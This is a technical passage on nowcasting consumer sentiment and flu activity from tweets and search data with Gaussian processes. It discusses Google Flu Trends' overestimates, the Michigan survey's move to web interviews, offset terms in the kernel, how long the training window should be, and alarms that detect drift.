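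They then repeated the whole search for 497 words and symbols from a random sample of tweets. Of these, 23 (about 4.6%) had a stronger correlation than "Trump", including "enough", "wanted" and "17". Ferg and colleagues concluded that any signal was very weak. The comparison may overstate how well the "Trump" tweets did, because many of the other words appeared in fewer tweets a day, which makes their scores noisier and tends to lower their correlations.

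A modeller can test a Gaussian process the same way, by replacing the economic posts with posts on another subject, repeating every fitting step, and comparing the errors. For the Reddit models, this would show whether economic content mattered or whether posts on any subject would have identified the recent surveys equally well.

The same paper reviews conflicting evidence from elsewhere. Dutch messages containing the equivalents of "the" or "a" tracked consumer confidence as closely as messages with words about the economy. The general tone of online talk may reflect the public mood, or the two series may merely have shared a trend. A 2016 study by Cody, Reagan and colleagues, using tweets up to 2015, found correlations similar to the original ones, including for "job", the word that had failed in 2010.

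### When tweets and surveys should agree

An alternative explanation is that the link is real but appears only under certain conditions. In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) used ideas about how people come to post about the economy to predict which survey questions tweets should match. As they expected, the match was closest for questions about recent changes in the national economy and weaker for questions about people's own finances or the economy's present state. The match also varied greatly over time and seemed to appear when the economy was volatile.

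Some of that variation would occur even if the link never changed. Suppose the survey has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the online signal equals the indicator plus an independent error of 4 points. If the indicator has a standard deviation of 6 points in a turbulent year, the expected correlation between signal and survey is

6/√(6² + 4²) × 6/√(6² + 1.7²) ≈ 0.80

In a calm year with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same formula gives 0.34. The correlation can therefore fall from 0.80 to 0.34 without the signal becoming less accurate, so the signal's typical error is a better guide to its accuracy.

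Volatile periods also produce large trends, which make chance correlations larger, so the 2008–2009 data can't settle the dispute. A stronger test would be to fix the word list, formula and lag before the next downturn and then check whether the tweets follow the survey. Either way, if a signal works only in some periods, a nowcasting model needs a wide uncertainty band in the others.

### Google Flu Trends

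Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of an online signal. Early in 2013, its estimates of flu-like illness were more than double the official figure. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the beginning of September 2013.

The system's original design made errors likely. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 flu readings. Thousands of searches rise every winter, as flu does, so they can match the readings without being related to flu. This was a greater danger than pure noise, since the best of 50 million random series would have a correlation of less than 0.2 with 1,152 independent readings. The developers removed some seasonal searches by hand, including ones about high school basketball. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google revised it that year.

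Alarming news coverage may have contributed to the later overestimates by making healthy people search for flu, but coverage of one bad winter can't explain two years of errors. Changes to Google's search engine fit the timing better. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it announced that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have led users to search for flu without having it. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold tracked the system's errors, but this evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the full list of search terms.

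The remaining explanation is that the estimates depend on a few queries. In Lampos and colleagues' reconstruction, the query about RSV contributed more to the signal during the overestimates of 2011–12 than the leading flu query, "flu symptoms", which contributed 17.5%.

Despite these faults, the searches held useful information. Over the test period, the system's average error was 0.49 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.31 for a projection from older official reports and the season. Combining the two and correcting for the system's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. The system's estimates were mostly wrong in their overall level, which the official reports could have corrected within weeks.

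### Three changes and what the band does

A link can break because the online data change, their meaning changes, or the survey changes. The Gaussian process's uncertainty band responds differently to each.

If the mix of online data changes, the model receives posts or searches unlike any in its training window, although each kind of post still corresponds to the same public mood. In the earlier example, with survey readings of 72 at a sentiment score of −2.0 and 96 at 0.5, the uncertainty band at a score of −5 was almost as wide as the prior's. This is the safest kind of failure because users can see from the wide band that the estimate is unreliable.

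The model may give no warning when the meaning of the data changes. Suppose this week's score is −1.9, but the platform has just begun hiding cheerful posts, which lowers every score by 2.4. Without that change, the score would have been 0.5 and the nowcast 95.7. Because −1.9 is close to a score in the training data, the model gives a nowcast of 73.0 with a band from 68.1 to 78.0. The error is nine times the stated standard deviation.

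A much smaller change can also bias the nowcast. Along a straight line between the two readings, one unit of the score corresponds to 9.6 points of the indicator. If the platform lowered every score by 0.5, the nowcast would be about 4.8 points too low, and a band of plus or minus 5 points would contain the indicator only about half the time. The variance formula doesn't account for this error because it depends on how similar the features are to the training data, not on whether they still relate to the indicator in the same way.

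If the survey changes, the nowcast may still be right about the indicator, but it will not match the new survey readings. These errors look the same as those caused by a change in what the online data mean, so the modeller needs other information to tell the two causes apart.

### The Michigan survey moves to the web

The Michigan survey's switch to web interviews is a good test of these ideas, because its timing is known and the size of its effect is disputed. According to Hsu, web interviews made up 25% of the sample in April 2024, 50% in May, 75% in June and all of it from July. The university made the change gradually to avoid a sharp break in the series.

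That also made the effect hard to notice. Cummings and Tedeschi estimated that the switch lowered the index by 8.9 points in all, which works out to about 2.2 points a month. A monthly change had to reach 4.8 points to be statistically significant, so anyone checking one month at a time would have found nothing unusual.

Estimates of the total effect differ. Cummings and Tedeschi compared the index with Morning Consult's, which asks the same questions and had been conducted online throughout. Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024) reports that the university's own analysis found a 6.6-point difference.

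Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024) provides a partial check by testing whether the index had a stable relation to unemployment, inflation and the tone of economic news. It found a break around the 2024 switch with the published index, but not with Cummings and Tedeschi's adjusted index. With both, the relation was unstable around 2020 and 2023. The switch explained possibly less than half of the gap between sentiment and the level predicted from the economic data, so sentiment was unusually low for other reasons too.

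The university attributes the difference to people giving more favourable answers to a friendly interviewer than to a web page. It says it does not adjust the index because the effect varies from question to question and no single correction suits every user (Hsu, 2024, *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior*). It publishes the individual interviews from the transition so that users can make their own adjustment.

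A nowcasting model needs such an adjustment. Suppose a model with only online features uses a 48-month window and treats all readings alike. After a year of web interviews, three-quarters of the window still consists of telephone readings, so nowcasts of the next web reading would be about 6.7 points too high on average. After two years, the mixture of methods would add

½ × ½ × 8.9² ≈ 20

to the variance of the readings. A sampling variance of 2.9 would then look like a noise variance of about 23. The band would widen, but around an estimate that was still 4.5 points too high.

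The remedy is to give the web interviews their own offset. If a is the share of web interviews in a month and d is the prior standard deviation of the offset, the modeller adds this term to the kernel for each pair of readings:

d² a a′

Here a is 0 up to March 2024, then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model estimates the offset along with everything else and includes the offset's uncertainty in the band.

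The offset is hard to estimate from the series alone, because sentiment typically moves by about 5 points in four months. Interviews by both methods in the same month give a better estimate. With 300 interviews by each method, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, and the university had more than seven years of parallel web interviews.

### An offset that may not be constant

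A fixed offset works only if the new method's effect stays constant. The parallel interviews suggested that it does, and Hsu knew of no evidence that such effects vary with economic conditions. Later data make this less certain. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) combines the Michigan index with five other measures of sentiment and lets the error in the Michigan index drift over time. The estimated error averaged about zero before 2024 and was about 10 points just after the switch. By June 2026, the model estimated that the index was 25 to 30 points too low.

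A constant difference between telephone and web interviews can't explain an error that nearly tripled after the survey had moved fully online. Most of the other measures also come from online surveys. The Chicago Fed suggests that the interview method may interact with the topics the survey covers, but it can't test this with its model.

The estimate also depends heavily on Morning Consult's competing index, which accounts for 93% of the variation in the combined measure. An index of economic sentiment on social media accounts for only 0.3%. The 25 to 30 points are therefore mostly the gap between Michigan and Morning Consult, and the model attributes any lasting gap to Michigan by design. The result would look much the same if Morning Consult's respondents had grown more cheerful than the public.

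Consumer spending offers only weak evidence about which index is right. Spending forecasts that used the combined measure have generally been more accurate than those that used the Michigan index, but until late 2025 both were less accurate than forecasts that used no sentiment measure.

Online interviews can also raise an index rather than lower it. In November 2025, the University of Florida's sentiment index was 72.5 among 303 people interviewed by telephone and 81.8 among 265 members of a paid online panel. If individual answers vary as much as in the Michigan survey, the standard error of the 9.3-point gap is about 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The university suspects that some panel members rushed to collect their payment by repeatedly choosing answer 1, which was always the favourable one. It could not identify the false answers and has dropped the panel. It had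 used panel members since 2020, so a model fitted to the combined index would have been trained on several years of affected readings.

### Faults in the online data

Online signals have measurement errors of their own. Google Trends calculates its index from a sample of searches, so the same series downloaded on different days can have different values. This sampling error matters most for rare search terms, because the sample contains few searches for them. If the errors are independent, averaging ten downloads reduces them by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

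Rescaling to a maximum of 100 causes a separate problem, because Google Trends gives only whole numbers. If searches for unemployment benefits normally range from 40 to 60, and a crisis then brings a peak ten times the previous maximum, the normal range becomes 4 to 6 in a new download. Rounding leaves only three possible values in that range, which removes most of the movement a nowcast needs in ordinary months. The modeller can preserve the earlier detail by keeping the old download and using the overlapping weeks to put the new values on its scale.

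The index measures a share of all searches, so it also changes when the number of other searches changes. If chatbots replaced the same proportion of searches about unemployment benefits as of all searches, the index would stay the same. But if they replaced 30% of searches about benefits and only 10% of all searches, it would fall to 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of its former value, and the model would estimate that the labour market had improved. The new values could still lie well within the range of past values, in which case the band would not widen.

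Social media users are not a representative sample, but a nowcast can still work if the imbalance is constant. If young people always post twice as much as older people, the model learns the link with that imbalance included. Pasek and colleagues found that the match between tweets and surveys did not depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population. A change in who posts is more harmful. Suppose one group has an average sentiment score of 0.2 and another of −0.2. If the first group's share of posts rises from half to three-quarters, the average score rises from 0 to 0.1 even though neither group's sentiment has changed.

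Automated accounts add posts that reflect nobody's mood, but removing them does not always help. *Who's Tweeting About the President* (2020) points out that accounts not run by individuals may pass on news in ways that mirror the public's attention. Advertisements made up 27% of Conrad and colleagues' "jobs" tweets even after their supplier, Topsy, had removed spam using an undisclosed method. A change in such a filter would change the signal, and users could not correct for it.

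Access to online data can also end altogether. Apple bought Topsy, which no longer supplies tweets, so researchers can't extend a set of tweets collected through it with comparable data. A statistical agency that relied on one company's posts would have to rebuild its model if the company closed or withdrew the service. To link the old and new signals, the agency would need a period when both were available.

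### What a short training window costs

The usual way to handle a changing link between online data and a survey is to fit the model only to recent data. This limits the error from outdated data but leaves less data to learn from.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the gap between an online signal and the indicator moves each month by a random amount with standard deviation q, and each survey measures the gap with an independent error of σ. If the modeller estimates next month's gap as the average over the last n months, then

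mean squared error ≈ σ²/n + q²n/3

The first part is the noise that remains after averaging, and the second is the drift since the readings in the window were taken. The best window is about √3 × σ/q months long. The table gives the typical error in points for σ = 5.

| Window | Slow drift (q = 0.1) | Moderate drift (q = 0.5) | Fast drift (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
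| 24 months | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 48 months | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 96 months | 0.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

With moderate drift, the best window is about 17 months. A model that estimates how several features relate to the indicator needs a longer one. With five coefficients instead of one, the first part of the error becomes 5σ²/n, and the best window rises to about 39 months. A short window also drops rare events from the training data. By 2020, a four-year window contained no recession, so the model had no data from 2008 to draw on.

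The modeller can instead make a Gaussian process discount old data gradually by multiplying its online kernel by a time kernel with a long length scale. In the example with the hidden cheerful posts, the reading of 72 was five years old. With a Matérn 3/2 time kernel and a length scale of five years, the nowcast becomes 82.2 and its band runs from 64.9 to 99.4, which includes the correct figure of 95.7. The drawback is that the band is wide even when the meaning of the data has not changed. If the data contain too few past changes to determine the length scale, the modeller also has to choose it by judgement.

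### Monitoring and recalibration

The modeller can check the nowcast against each new survey reading. Counting misses, meaning readings outside the 95% band, is a slow check because it ignores whether they fall above or below the band. Suppose a calibrated nowcast has a predictive standard deviation of 5.7 points, and a new survey method lowers every reading by 8.9 points. The band would then contain about 66% of readings. An alarm that requires at least two misses in six monthly readings would go off 67% of the time, compared with 3% if nothing had changed.

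Averaging the errors with their signs works better. The modeller divides each error by its stated standard deviation and raises the alarm when the six-month average is above 1 or below -1. If the errors are independent, this detects the same shift 92% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Nowcast errors tend to persist from month to month, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. Adaptive conformal methods would also widen the band after such misses, but they would not correct the bias in the nowcast itself.

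An alarm doesn't identify the cause. If one online signal departs from the survey while other signals still agree with the survey, that signal has probably changed. If several signals and a competing survey all depart from it in the same direction, the survey is the more likely cause. Cummings and Tedeschi used this reasoning in their comparison with Morning Consult, but the growing gap since then shows that the reasoning is limited when only one close competitor exists.

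Regular surveys keep errors from accumulating, as the official flu reports could have done for Google's estimates. The longer the interval between surveys, the further the link between them and the online data can drift. If an online signal had followed the Chicago Fed's combined measure, a model fitted to the Michigan index in mid-2024 and never refitted would have been 15 to 20 points above the published index by June 2026. Refitting would have closed that gap, but whether it made the nowcasts more accurate about the public mood depends on which index was right. An agency that changes its survey should therefore run the old and new methods side by side for long enough to measure the difference.
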